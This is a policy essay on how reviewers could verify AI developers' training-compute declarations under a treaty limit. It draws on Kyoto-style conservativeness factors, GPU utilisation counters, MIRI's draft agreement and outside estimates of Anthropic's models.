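Most outsiders do not have power readings either, so they estimate training compute from prices, chip purchases and the speed at which a model answers. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer gave a rare indication of how accurate these estimates are. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) states that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

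The statement did not specify whether the figure included reinforcement learning, which a reviewer would want to know first. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that a clarification on social media established that it did. Kaplan also wrote "most", so the largest models may have used more.

Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of this kind, explained in a reply to backslashN which of his assumptions he now doubted. He had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. His revised assumptions imply about a quarter of that:

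| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Implied operations (6 × parameters × tokens) | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |

Nesov had inferred the model's size partly from what Anthropic charges for it, which required assuming how efficiently the company's chips run when they serve customers. He had assumed 60 to 70 per cent and now thinks 40 per cent is more likely. An error in the model's size affects the compute estimate twice, because he also derives the number of tokens from the number of parameters. Reducing the size by 31 per cent therefore cuts the compute by 52 per cent, even if the number of tokens per parameter stays the same. The number format also affects the conversion between chips and operations. Nesov says the 8-bit peak of Nvidia's newest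 chips, called Rubin, is 4.4 times their 16-bit peak, so a wrong guess about the format would matter even more for those chips.

Outsiders disagree even with one another about other companies' training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that some people put one xAI run at 10²⁷ operations and others at close to 10²⁶. Anthropic had also corrected an outsider before, contacting a writer after publication to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model, according to the writer's note reproduced in Willison (2025).

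Kaplan's statement is a kind of declaration. He had access to the records but published no figures for individual models, so outsiders cannot check how far off the estimates were. A developer also has a reason to prefer low figures, because California's threshold is 10²⁶. Still, Kaplan is probably right that the estimates were too high, since the estimators had to guess nearly every input and Nesov found a plausible set of assumptions that fits the lower figure.

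For reviewers without inside data, an error that mostly goes in one direction is worse than a random one. Averaging ten outside estimates does not help if all ten wrongly assume that the developer trained in 8-bit. Suppose such estimates are typically three times too high. A developer that used 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations would appear to have used 2.9 × 10²⁵ and face a false accusation. If reviewers divided every estimate by three to correct for this, they would wrongly clear a developer whose estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ was accurate. Nobody knows the right correction, because developers seldom publish the true figures, and an error found in estimates for Anthropic may not apply to xAI or to a laboratory in China.

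Public information can therefore give reviewers a reason to ask questions, but it cannot replace a developer's answers when the declared figure is close to a limit. Some developers may give reviewers access voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place independent evaluators inside the company, with access to systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessors. The evaluators would monitor measures such as the company's compute allocation. With that access, they could read utilisation from the logs instead of inferring it from prices.

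## Tiers and conservative defaults for compute declarations

A treaty that depends on developers' answers also needs a rule for developers with poor records. Negotiators could build one from the IPCC's tiers and Kyoto's conservativeness factors. The rulebook below is an illustration for the invented treaty with a limit of 10²⁵ operations. No law or treaty contains such rules.

### Three tiers of records

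| Tier | What the developer provides | How reviewers get the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Number and type of chips, start and end dates | Chips × calendar time × peak speed × a default utilisation of 60 per cent |
| 2 | Summary logs of running time and utilisation, plus parameters and tokens | Both standard formulas, using the higher result unless the developer explains the gap |
| 3 | Counter readings from the chips or tamper-resistant records, open to inspection | Measured operations, minus those the rules exclude |

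The tier 1 default is at the top of the 20 to 60 per cent range that Erben and colleagues give as usual utilisation for language models. The developer in the earlier example used 5,000 chips for 4.8 million seconds and declared 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Without a utilisation record, its total would be 1.42 × 10²⁵ before any conservativeness factor. If the developer also could not show that it trained in 16-bit, reviewers would use the 8-bit peak speed and get 2.8 × 10²⁵.

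Tier 1 is mainly a way to clear smaller runs with little effort. With the same dates and type of chip, a developer with up to about 3,500 chips is under the limit even at 60 per cent and needs no better records. The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes a similar sequence, in which firms can start with a rough estimate from their hardware and use the result to decide whether they need a more precise one.

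For tier 2, Erben and colleagues recommend averages for the whole cluster instead of a log for every chip, because in a cluster of 100,000 chips some hardware fails about every half hour. They also want developers to report the results of both standard formulas and use their harmonic mean. This is a poor choice near a limit, because the harmonic mean of two different numbers is always below their ordinary average. If the limit is 10²⁵ and the formulas give 1.05 × 10²⁵ and 9.2 × 10²⁴, the harmonic mean is 9.8 × 10²⁴ and the developer falls below the limit. A conservative rule would use the higher result until the developer explained the difference.

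Reviewers could also check the run against the total capacity of the data centre. The UNFCCC guidance on adjustments requires reviewers who adjust several categories to make the results agree with total fuel consumption, which is usually better known than its parts. Similarly, all the work a developer declares should add up to what its chips could have done.

Tier 3 uses counters that are already on the chips. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, a study by engineers at the chipmaker Nvidia, estimate utilisation from two readings:

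utilisation ≈ share of cycles in which the matrix units are busy × (actual clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

The counters also include operations spent recomputing activations, which can be a large share of the total. In an example in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, while the declared figure is 10²⁵. Under a conservative rule, the developer could subtract the difference only after showing the settings that caused it.

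Some researchers have proposed records that are harder to falsify. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes special processors that attach a "receipt" to each intermediate result, recording how much computation produced it. Inspectors would add up the receipts back to the start of training. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that a log of a million sources would take only about 30 megabytes. A developer could still try to disguise the results of an earlier run as outside data, so the proposal would either require an audited explanation for outside data or delay its entry.

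### Money and secrecy

The example run took 6.7 million chip-hours, which would cost about 13 million dollars at an assumed price of 2 dollars per chip-hour. Tier 1 records cost almost nothing to keep, but a developer that relied on them would have to stop the run after 39 days instead of 56 to stay under the limit.

Better records cost little by comparison. According to Pedersen and colleagues, reading the counters does not slow training or require changes to the training code. Tier 2 logs may be harder to get than counter readings, because each training program has to calculate its own utilisation. Only about a fifth of workloads did so in the Nvidia clusters that Pedersen and colleagues examined. Inspection would add to the cost of tier 3. At 1,000 dollars a day, an inspection that took 150 working days, like an in-country review under Kyoto, would cost 150,000 dollars, or about 1 per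 cent of the cost of the run. Special processors would cost more, but nobody can say how much until someone builds them at scale.

The loss of secrecy is the larger drawback. Tier 1 reveals the size of a cluster and the dates of a run. Tier 2 adds the number of parameters and the amount of data, which Erben and colleagues consider more sensitive than utilisation. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in December 2026 that disclosing training compute has a competitive disadvantage, but he thought the subject had become important enough to justify it.

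Under tier 3, inspectors see the most evidence but do not have to publish it. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, worked this way when it inspected how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material. This arrangement would suit a compute limit fairly well, since the public mainly needs to know whether a training run was under the limit. A rival government would find it harder to accept if none of its own inspectors took part.

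### How accurate the records are

Pedersen and colleagues compared software logs with counter readings for 608 training jobs on Nvidia's H100 chips. Average utilisation was 25.1 per cent in the logs and 25.0 per cent on the counters, but the two measurements of an individual job differed by about 6 percentage points on average. For one job with 288 chips, the logs showed 54 per cent and the counters 26. The model was a mixture of experts that compressed its data before passing them to the experts, but the software had counted the experts' work as if the data were uncompressed.

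That mistake would make a developer declare too much, which does not harm other states. In another job, however, the log showed 26 per cent and the counters showed 34 per cent. If a gap of that size meant the log had missed operations, a developer that declared 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations would really have used 1.24 × 10²⁵.

In the uncertainty budget for the example run, counters reduced the error in utilisation to 5 per cent, or 2 percentage points at 40 per cent utilisation. The Nvidia results suggest that this accuracy is possible but not routine. In tests on single matrix multiplications, corrected counter readings were within 2 points of the true value at least 95 per cent of the time. During a month of training on 6,144 newer chips, utilisation figures from logs and counters were within 1 point of each other on average. But in 49 jobs with 1,024 chips each, they differed by about 4 points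 at around 35 per cent utilisation, a relative gap of 12 per cent. A treaty should therefore not set the error at 5 per cent merely because a developer has installed counters.

### Kyoto's factors at the limit

If the developer guesses utilisation, the example run has an uncertainty of 16 per cent. Kyoto's factor for that band is 1.06, which raises the total to 1.006 × 10²⁵, just over the limit. If the developer logs utilisation, the uncertainty is 8 per cent and the factor is 1.02, so the total is 9.7 × 10²⁴, which is under the limit. The run used the same amount of compute in both cases, so whether the developer has broken the treaty depends only on its records.

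The rulebook applies a factor to every declaration, whereas Kyoto's reviewers applied one only to figures they replaced. Under Kyoto's practice, the well-logged run would count as 9.5 × 10²⁴. But a developer could then plan a run to end exactly at the limit and have an even chance of exceeding it.

Even the result for the guessed run depends on how Kyoto grouped uncertainties. The table uses 1.06, the factor for an uncertainty of 20 per cent, for everything between 10 and 30 per cent. The formula behind the table gives 1.052 for 16 per cent, which puts the total less than 0.1 per cent below the limit. This rounding rarely matters in a national inventory, but near a compute limit it would be better to use the formula directly. Developers would then have a reason to argue over every percentage point of uncertainty, however.

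### Who bears the error

The choice of percentile matters more than the rounding. Kyoto used the 75th. For the 95th percentile, the formula is:

CF = (1 + U)^(1.645 ÷ 1.96)

At an uncertainty of 8 per cent, this gives a factor of 1.067. Even the well-logged run then exceeds the limit, at about 1.01 × 10²⁵. The table below shows the highest figure a developer could declare without going over the limit, in units of 10²⁴ operations and without Kyoto's bands:

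| Percentile | Chance that a run at the maximum is really over the limit | Utilisation guessed (16%) | Utilisation logged (8%) | Best records (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50th (no factor) | 50% | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 75th | 25% | 9.50 | 9.74 | 9.83 |
| 90th | 10% | 9.08 | 9.51 | 9.68 |
| 95th | 5% | 8.83 | 9.37 | 9.59 |

The example run, at 9.49 before rounding, passes at the 75th percentile with guessed utilisation, at the 90th with logs, and at the 95th only with the best records. There is no mathematical reason to prefer one row over another.

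Without a conservative factor, other states bear the risk of error, because half of the developers who declare exactly 10²⁵ will have exceeded it. If the factor is set at the 95th percentile, developers bear most of that risk. A developer with good logs gives up about 6 per cent of the compute it could otherwise use, and a developer that guesses gives up about 12 per cent. Some developers who comply will also be judged in breach. The guessed run has a roughly three-in-four chance of being within the limit, but Kyoto's factor of 1.06 would still put its adjusted figure over.

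This is less harsh if developers know the rule before they start. The developer can then pass with Kyoto's factor of 1.06 by ending its 56-day run about eight hours early, or at the 95th percentile with good logs by ending it about 17 hours early. These are small changes if planned for, but a factor announced after training could turn a lawful run into a violation.

Negotiators could get similar protection by setting a lower limit instead of applying a conservativeness factor. However, a lower limit would restrict careful and careless developers equally, so no developer would gain by keeping better logs.

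There is also a case against the 95th percentile. A run 3 per cent over the limit is hardly more dangerous than one 3 per cent under, since 10²⁵ is a round number and models do not suddenly change there. On safety grounds alone, the 75th percentile is probably enough if developers have good logs. The stronger reason for a higher percentile is political, because rival governments may doubt that the limit means much if a quarter of the runs at the permitted maximum are really over it.

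### Which training phases need better records

The calculation so far covers pre-training only. Suppose the treaty counted every phase, and another developer's 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations included synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Key category analysis could show where better records are worth the effort. The last column gives each phase's share after multiplying its operations by their uncertainty, as in the IPCC's Approach 2.

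| Phase | Operations (10²⁴) | Share | Uncertainty | Share weighted by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6.7 | 71% | 8% | 29% |
| Generating synthetic data | 1.7 | 18% | 60% | 56% |
| Generating attempts for reinforcement learning | 0.7 | 7% | 30% | 12% |
| Learning from the attempts | 0.4 | 4% | 15% | 3% |

Under the IPCC's 95 per cent rule, the three largest phases are key categories and need tier 2 or 3 methods. Only the phase of learning from the attempts may use tier 1. Erben and colleagues suggest a much looser test, which exempts techniques from detailed tracking if they fall below a significance threshold of 20 per cent. If that means 20 per cent of the total, only pre-training would need detailed records here, although the other phases together make up 29 per cent of the operations.

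Synthetic data has the largest weighted share, so its uncertainty should be reduced first. If the errors are independent, the total has an uncertainty of 12 per cent, so Kyoto's factor is 1.06 and the run is over the limit. Reducing the uncertainty of the pre-training records from 8 to 5 per cent only lowers the total uncertainty to about 11.5 per cent. Reducing the uncertainty of the synthetic data to 20 per cent lowers the total uncertainty to 7 per cent, so the factor falls to 1.02 and the run is within the limit.

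A training phase can be important for a model's abilities but use too little compute to need detailed records. Erben and colleagues calculate that refining a 405-billion-parameter model using preferences between answers took about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, compared with 4 × 10²⁵ for the original training. The IPCC lets compilers add key categories by judgement, but reviewers checking a limit on operations have no reason to add this phase. A government worried about how such a phase changes a model should test the model.

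Key category analysis also doesn't account for how close a run is to the limit. If the developer guesses 40 per cent utilisation for the smallest phase and reviewers replace it with 60 per cent, the phase grows from 0.4 × 10²⁴ to 0.6 × 10²⁴ and the total from 9.5 × 10²⁴ to 9.7 × 10²⁴. The same change would put a run declared at 9.9 × 10²⁴ over the limit. Reviewers should therefore require better records for any phase whose tier 1 figure could push the total over the limit, however small its share.

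### Where the climate rules do not fit

Kyoto's factors were based mostly on uncertainties that the IPCC had already published. No international body has published such figures for compute, so the example has to use invented ones.

A table should assign an uncertainty to each kind of record, such as software logs without counter readings, so that a developer can get a lower factor only by keeping better records. Developers should not supply the uncertainty themselves, for the same reason that adjustments under the Kyoto Protocol did not use states' own uncertainty ranges. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish an estimate of their own error rate, along with any discrepancies their auditor could not resolve. That information would be useful, but it would be a poor basis for a factor.

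A compute limit also applies to each run separately, whereas an inventory total is a sum of many categories. If one developer declares too little compute and another too much, the errors cancel in the world's total, but the first developer has wrongly passed and the second may have wrongly failed.

Small omissions are also more serious. The Frontier Model Forum would allow approximations that together change the total by less than 5 per cent. This is sensible for a run far from any threshold, but the example run is only 5 per cent below the limit. Under the rulebook, such approximations would have to either count towards the uncertainty or overestimate the total.

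Defaults for compute also go out of date faster than climate defaults. Under Kyoto's guidance, reviewers who replaced a nitrous oxide factor for road transport were to allow for the spread of catalytic converters, but cars change slowly compared with AI chips. Pedersen and colleagues give 16-bit peak speeds of 125 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's V100 chip, 989 trillion for the later H100 and 2,500 trillion for the GB200.

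Reviewers can look up a new chip's peak speed, but newer chips also support smaller number formats, which have higher peak speeds. Suppose a developer trains in 16-bit at 40 per cent utilisation and has no records. On an H100, a default of 60 per cent of the 8-bit peak is three times the true speed. On a GB200, which also supports 4-bit numbers, 60 per cent of the 4-bit peak is six times the true speed, so the same rule is twice as harsh.

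### Building a table of defaults

The easiest source of defaults would be declarations that had already passed review. The secretariat could average them by chip, number format and type of model, with the same exclusions that Kyoto's reviewers used when they averaged similar countries. But only a few companies train models near 10²⁵ operations. If a published average covered three companies, each could use its own figure to work out the average of the other two. The secretariat would need to keep the data confidential and publish only rounded defaults.

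A public laboratory could fill the gaps by renting each new type of chip, training a few standard models on it and publishing the counter readings. It would probably achieve lower utilisation than the best companies, so the default should not be based on its results alone.

The default utilisation has to be above what the best developers achieve, or they will have a reason to discard their logs. The Nvidia data show the danger of setting it too low. If utilisation followed a bell curve, the 95th percentile of the 608 jobs would be about 43 per cent. A typical developer, whose utilisation was only 25 per cent, would find that default much fairer than 60 per cent. But the jobs came from one internal research group, and a more efficient company might reach 50 per cent. With 4,800 chips and the same running time as in the example, its run would take 1.14 × 10²⁵ operations. If the company kept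 no records, reviewers using the 43 per cent default would enter 9.8 × 10²⁴, and the run would pass.

A high default can discourage safety testing if the tests share a cluster with training. Tier 1 counts all the chips for the whole period, so a developer without separate records for its tests could lower its total by testing less. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) lists avoiding disincentives to responsible risk management as an aim of accounting standards. The rulebook could let a developer subtract tests that it had logged separately, even if its other records were poor.

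Kyoto's lead reviewers could recommend updates to the conservativeness factors, which the convention's scientific advisory body had to approve. A compute treaty could copy this process but would need a fixed timetable. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the EU's threshold twice a year and publishing likely changes in advance, because training runs usually take two to six months. The same interval would suit a table of defaults. Each run should keep the defaults that applied when it started, so that an update could not put a developer over the limit halfway through training. For a chip not yet in the table, reviewers could use the manufacturer's peak speed and the highest default for any similar chip until they had data.

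## Expert review in a draft treaty that limits training compute

Such a rulebook would need to be part of a treaty. Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods, have drafted one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles with commentary. No government has adopted the draft. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not exist yet and that many of its numbers are guesses, but the text is specific enough to show where an expert review would fit.

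### The limits and the reasons for them

| Threshold | Operations | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored | 10²² | A new run above this needs approval in advance |
| Strict post-training | 10²³ | The draft prohibits further training of an existing model above this |
| Strict | 10²⁴ | The draft prohibits any run above this |

The strict threshold is a tenth of the EU's. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a run of that size would cost around a million dollars. The threshold is below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. People could keep using existing models.

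The draft treaty limits training operations because developers can estimate them in advance. MIRI would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until after training, when it may be too late. Nobody knows how many operations a dangerous model would need, and MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff, where the right response is to brake. It also expects the treaty to take one or two years to come into force, while better methods let developers train more capable models with the same number of operations. The monitored threshold is high enough that hobbyists should not cross it by accident, since 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about a week to reach it.

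These are good reasons for a low limit if one shares MIRI's view of the danger, but they do not favour 10²⁴ over, say, 3 × 10²³ or 3 × 10²⁴. MIRI calls the choice a gamble, but reviewers would still have to apply the limit exactly.

### Approval by two governments

Before a training run above 10²² operations, the state hosting it must report it to the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's expert staff. The report includes all the training code and data and an estimate of the total operations. The staff may read the code and data under supervision, and can refuse the run if they do not get enough access. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must then both approve the run in writing. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if it finds worrying abilities.

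This is much stricter than the Kyoto Protocol, under which states emitted first and reported later. It may be too strict at the lower end. If a training run of 10²⁴ operations costs $1 million, one of 10²² costs about $10,000, yet the smaller run would also need inspectors from two governments on site. The technical body can exempt activities it considers safe, such as training for medical technology.

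An Executive Council governs the treaty. Its first members are the United States and China, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says they may remain the only ones. The Council acts by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. The body's director-general can change the thresholds in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

The technical body must pass everything it receives to the American and Chinese governments without filtering it. A different version of the training rules, *Article IV* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, keeps information about declared runs confidential unless the treaty's agency finds a violation. In that version, 30 days without a response from the agency also counts as approval, though the agency can extend the period and states can appeal against excessive delays.

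### When the figure is in doubt

The draft counts operations either as their 16-bit equivalent or as the total in the format used, whichever is higher, so switching to 8-bit numbers does not reduce the total. But its articles contain no method for estimating utilisation, no permitted margin of error and no default for missing records. The definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning but does not mention generating synthetic data. Scher and colleagues leave many technical details to annexes that negotiators would write later.

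Suppose an American developer declares a run of 9.5 × 10²³ operations, and Chinese inspectors calculate 1.05 × 10²⁴. If the run has not started, the inspectors can withhold approval or demand changes without anyone having to decide whose figure is right. The United States could complain to the Council, but China is a member and could block any decision.

If the training run is already over, the same rules favour the developer. China notifies the United States of its concern, and the United States must acknowledge this within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. China can then ask the Council to find a violation, but the United States could presumably block that finding too. The governments would be left with different figures and no procedure for choosing between them.

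This is riskier than a dispute over emission allowances. The draft lets states take "Protective Actions", including cyber operations and military strikes as a last resort, where they have credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty. It also presumes that unauthorised development above the limits has that aim. The presumption might not apply to an approved run that overshot by 5 per cent, since the technical body had authorised it, but the text is unclear on this. The Council reviews such actions only under the same consensus rule.

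The draft does have some conservative defaults, but they prevent or stop computation instead of assigning a cautious estimate to it. Staff can refuse a run if they lack access to its data, and operators must power down chips whose use the technical body cannot verify. Baker and colleagues point to a similar practice in nuclear non-proliferation, where inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. A shutdown is a reasonable response to a state that hides its chips, but a crude one to a developer with a poor utilisation log, where a cautious estimate would do less damage.

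### A review team for compute figures

The technical body could keep a roster of reviewers and send a small team to every training run that might come close to the limit. This team is an illustration, and the draft contains nothing like it.

Governments could nominate the reviewers, as they did for the climate convention's roster. A team of five might have one American, one Chinese and three people from other states, so that neither power had a majority. The draft's surprise inspections are similar, in that both the accusing and the accused state approve the inspectors. Government AI safety institutes could also nominate reviewers, since they would know which of their staff can read a training log. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty in which an international network of these institutes oversees audits.

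Conflicts of interest would be harder to manage than under Kyoto. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to the most advanced models. A reviewer employed by a competitor would gain from seeing the developer's methods and from giving an estimate high enough to stop the run, while one hoping for a job with the developer would gain from giving a low estimate. A rule that excluded everyone who had ever worked for a developer would rule out many of the people who best understand large training runs.

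Counting operations does not require the rarest of these people, however. Engineers who run supercomputers at universities and national laboratories have much of the necessary skill. The technical body could employ reviewers on salary, forbid them to hold shares in AI or chip companies, and make them wait two years before reviewing a former employer or joining a company they had reviewed. The developer could object to one or two named reviewers but not to the whole team. Company employees could still help write the general rules and give evidence. Pay is the weak point, because the body would compete for staff with some of the richest companies in the world.

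On site, the team would need the list of chips, the job records, the counter readings, the number format, the size of the model and the number of tokens. It could count operations without copying the model or reading the training data, although the draft's other inspectors may need the data for their own checks. Under the draft, inspectors cannot take data or storage devices away, so the team should finish any substitute calculation before it leaves. Kyoto's reviewers, by contrast, lost access to confidential papers before they calculated adjustments.

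Both governments could receive the team's total, its uncertainty range and any disagreement among the reviewers. The public could learn whether the run was within the limit and whether the team had replaced the developer's figure. METR's report on Anthropic suggests a useful safeguard, a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret, so a public summary will sometimes be vague.

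A panel of three could hear appeals, with one member chosen by the state under review, one by the technical body and a chair from a third country. Appeals should not go to the Council, because the state under review might have a veto there. The reviewers would explain their figure as witnesses and have no vote. If the dispute was about what the treaty counts, such as whether it counts synthetic data, the panel could apply the stricter reading to that run and ask the Council to settle the rule for later ones.

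In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) apply similar reasoning to limits on the compute that companies use to improve their models. They would rather count something harmless than miss something that speeds up AI progress. They also treat small uses of compute as negligible, which would be unsafe for a training run 5 per cent below a limit.

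The panel would have to work quickly. The enforcement branch took about nine weeks to deal with Slovakia's adjustments, longer than many training runs last. At 2 dollars per chip-hour, pausing 500 chips costs 24,000 dollars a day, so a ten-day pause for an appeal would add about 18 per cent to the cost of a run of 9.5 × 10²³ operations. An appeal before training begins would be much cheaper, because the developer could use the chips for something else.

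### What reviewers could check for themselves

Many reviews could be short. The harshest default in the rulebook would triple the total of a typical developer with H100 chips, so a declared total of up to about 3.3 × 10²³ would still stay below the limit. Reviewers could clear the compute figure for such a run from their own offices, provided the chip list and dates were reliable.

For a run closer to the limit, the most direct check is to repeat part of it. The draft lists rerunning declared work among its verification methods. If the counters record 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations in one training step and the full run took 250,000 steps, the total is 9.5 × 10²³ operations. Reviewers could choose which steps to repeat on site, so the result would not depend on the developer's utilisation figure. They would still need evidence for the number of steps and for any computation outside the main run.

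The other check starts from the data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest asking how much chip time the declared work explains:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed utilisation)

Suppose a developer runs 500 H100 chips for 4.8 million seconds, or about 667,000 chip-hours, and declares 9.5 × 10²³ operations. If reviewers assume 50 per cent utilisation, the declared operations would account for only about 533,000 chip-hours, and the remaining fifth of the chip-hours could have performed another 2.4 × 10²³ operations. But the declaration may be honest, because at 40 per cent utilisation the declared operations would account for all the chip-hours.

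Assuming high utilisation therefore produces false alarms, while assuming low utilisation could leave real spare capacity unexamined. Baker and colleagues suggest using the best utilisation achievable in practice, rather than a large overestimate, and helping developers to reach it. They also recommend starting with a request for clarification when a finding is ambiguous, and moving to closer investigation, more intrusive checks or a precautionary pause only if necessary. A review team's cautious estimate could be an additional step before the pause.

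Their report describes six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and external sensors. The others rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soon, but it is unclear how well they would work. The technical layers need substantial research before they could withstand a determined government.

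Baker and colleagues studied the use of thousands of chips over several months, but 500 H100 chips at 40 per cent utilisation reach the draft's strict threshold in about 59 days. Their findings are therefore better evidence for a limit of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ than for the lower one MIRI chose.

### Stopping a run in time

Correcting an emissions figure a year late still protects other states, because the country that reported it loses allowances it could have used or sold. But after a forbidden training run, the developer has a finished model that it can copy and use even if the accounts are corrected later. Kyoto's reviewers had up to 25 weeks after an inventory was due just to send the state their list of problems.

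A compute review would have to start with the developer's training plan. The developer could submit the number of chips, dates, number format, model size and token count 30 days before training. The review team would ask questions, make a conservative estimate of the total compute and set a limit at which the run must stop. It would then compare the compute used so far with the plan every week or two.

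In this example, 500 chips achieve 44 per cent utilisation instead of the planned 40. The last column applies 1.067, the 95th-percentile factor for a developer with good logs. All totals are in units of 10²³ operations, so the limit is 10:

| Day | Planned total | Actual total | With the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 28 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 42 | 7.2 | 7.9 | 8.4 |
| 49 | 8.4 | 9.2 | 9.8 |
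| 56 (planned end) | 9.5 | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The gap is visible after two weeks, when the developer can still shorten the run or use fewer chips. If nobody checked until the end, the run would finish 4 per cent over the limit. The draft already includes an approval stage and the power to pause a run, so it lacks only the running total and a rule for stopping.

This answers most of the objection, but a team can miss an error, and the draft's listed penalties for a violation include sanctions and loss of hardware but not deletion of the model. A treaty would need a rule for models that turn out to be over the limit, such as barring access to them until an appeal is over.

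### Runs that nobody declares

Reviewers cannot find an undeclared training run by examining declarations. The Kyoto Protocol's review teams had a milder form of this problem, since they could compare a state with its neighbours and notice a missing emissions source, whereas a secret training run leaves no gap in a standard reporting table.

The draft treaty requires states to register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips, move it to a declared facility and update the register every 90 days. The technical body tracks new chips from the factory and approves transfers. On credible evidence, the Council can order a surprise inspection, up to 20 times a year in each country, and the state must grant access within 24 hours. The Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could apparently each block an inspection at home. In practice,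 they would rely on their own intelligence services to watch each other.

Scher and colleagues think those services can probably locate data centres with around 10,000 H100 chips, but are less confident about much smaller ones. This is a serious weakness for the treaty, but not a reason to drop the review. Registration shows which chips exist, while the review checks how their owners used them. The review also depends on the register, because an account of chip-hours is useless if it leaves out some of the chips.

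### Secrets and rival governments

Data on a power station's fuel use is seldom worth stealing, but a competitor could learn a great deal from a leading developer's training code. Anthropic told METR that it had removed information that could speed up other developers. The draft increases the risk of exposure by passing everything to both governments, so an American company might reasonably fear that its methods would reach China, and a Chinese company might fear that its methods would reach the United States.

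Calculating a compute figure doesn't require most of the secrets. Baker and colleagues would have automated tests examine the sensitive material and report as little as whether the run complied. People would look more closely only if the result was unclear. Until such tests exist, the team could work on site and send the two governments its figures but not the code. *Article IV* is closer to this than the main draft. A government that sees only a total, however, has to trust the people who calculated it.

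That trust may be missing. A state that believes its rival is trying to hold it back may reject any figure from a team that includes the rival's expert, especially if the figure includes a deliberate margin. The Paris Agreement's members agreed to review but not to adjustments, even though their targets were not binding. A limit on training compute would be binding and tied to national security.

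But the alternative to substituting a figure under the MIRI draft is to let a foreign inspector refuse a run without using a formula or publishing reasons. A developer would probably prefer a known table of factors, because it could then work out before it applies how many chips it may use and for how long. The two governments could agree that their inspectors will not refuse a run because of its size if the team's cautious total is below the limit. Each would give up some discretion in return for more predictable treatment of its own companies. They might not want this, since a government that distrusts the other may value its veto more.

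### A limit that ages

MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability has been falling by about a factor of three a year, and it thinks the recent trend is faster. At a factor of three a year, a run of 10²⁴ operations two years from now would produce a model as capable as one that takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations today. The harm done by a tonne of carbon dioxide does not grow this quickly.

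Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said in December 2026 that the company had recommended a training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶ since June, IT之家 reports. He said that relying on 10²⁶ alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside regulation. After learning that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ operations, backslashN worried that computing clusters too small to monitor might soon be dangerous, or might be already.

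To address this, the draft restricts research into more efficient training methods and has the technical body test new models so that it can lower the thresholds if necessary. The research restrictions are probably the least certain part of the plan, because ideas are much easier to hide than data centres. Lowering the thresholds is simpler, but each reduction extends the rules to smaller clusters, which are harder to find.

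Another option is to limit something closer to a model's ability than compute. Kaplan discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for companies to adopt common limits based partly on pre-training loss and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Pre-training loss reflects better methods, but not what a model learns in reinforcement learning. Reviewers would also have to agree on which text to use to measure it.

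Measuring training operations precisely is less useful if the limit on them soon becomes outdated. If training efficiency triples each year, 16 days of progress offset a 5 per cent difference in operations, and about seven weeks offset a 16 per cent difference. For safety alone, a treaty would gain more from revising its limit twice a year than from reducing the measurement error from 8 to 5 per cent. Rival states would still want the error to be small, because each needs to know that the other is keeping to the same limit.
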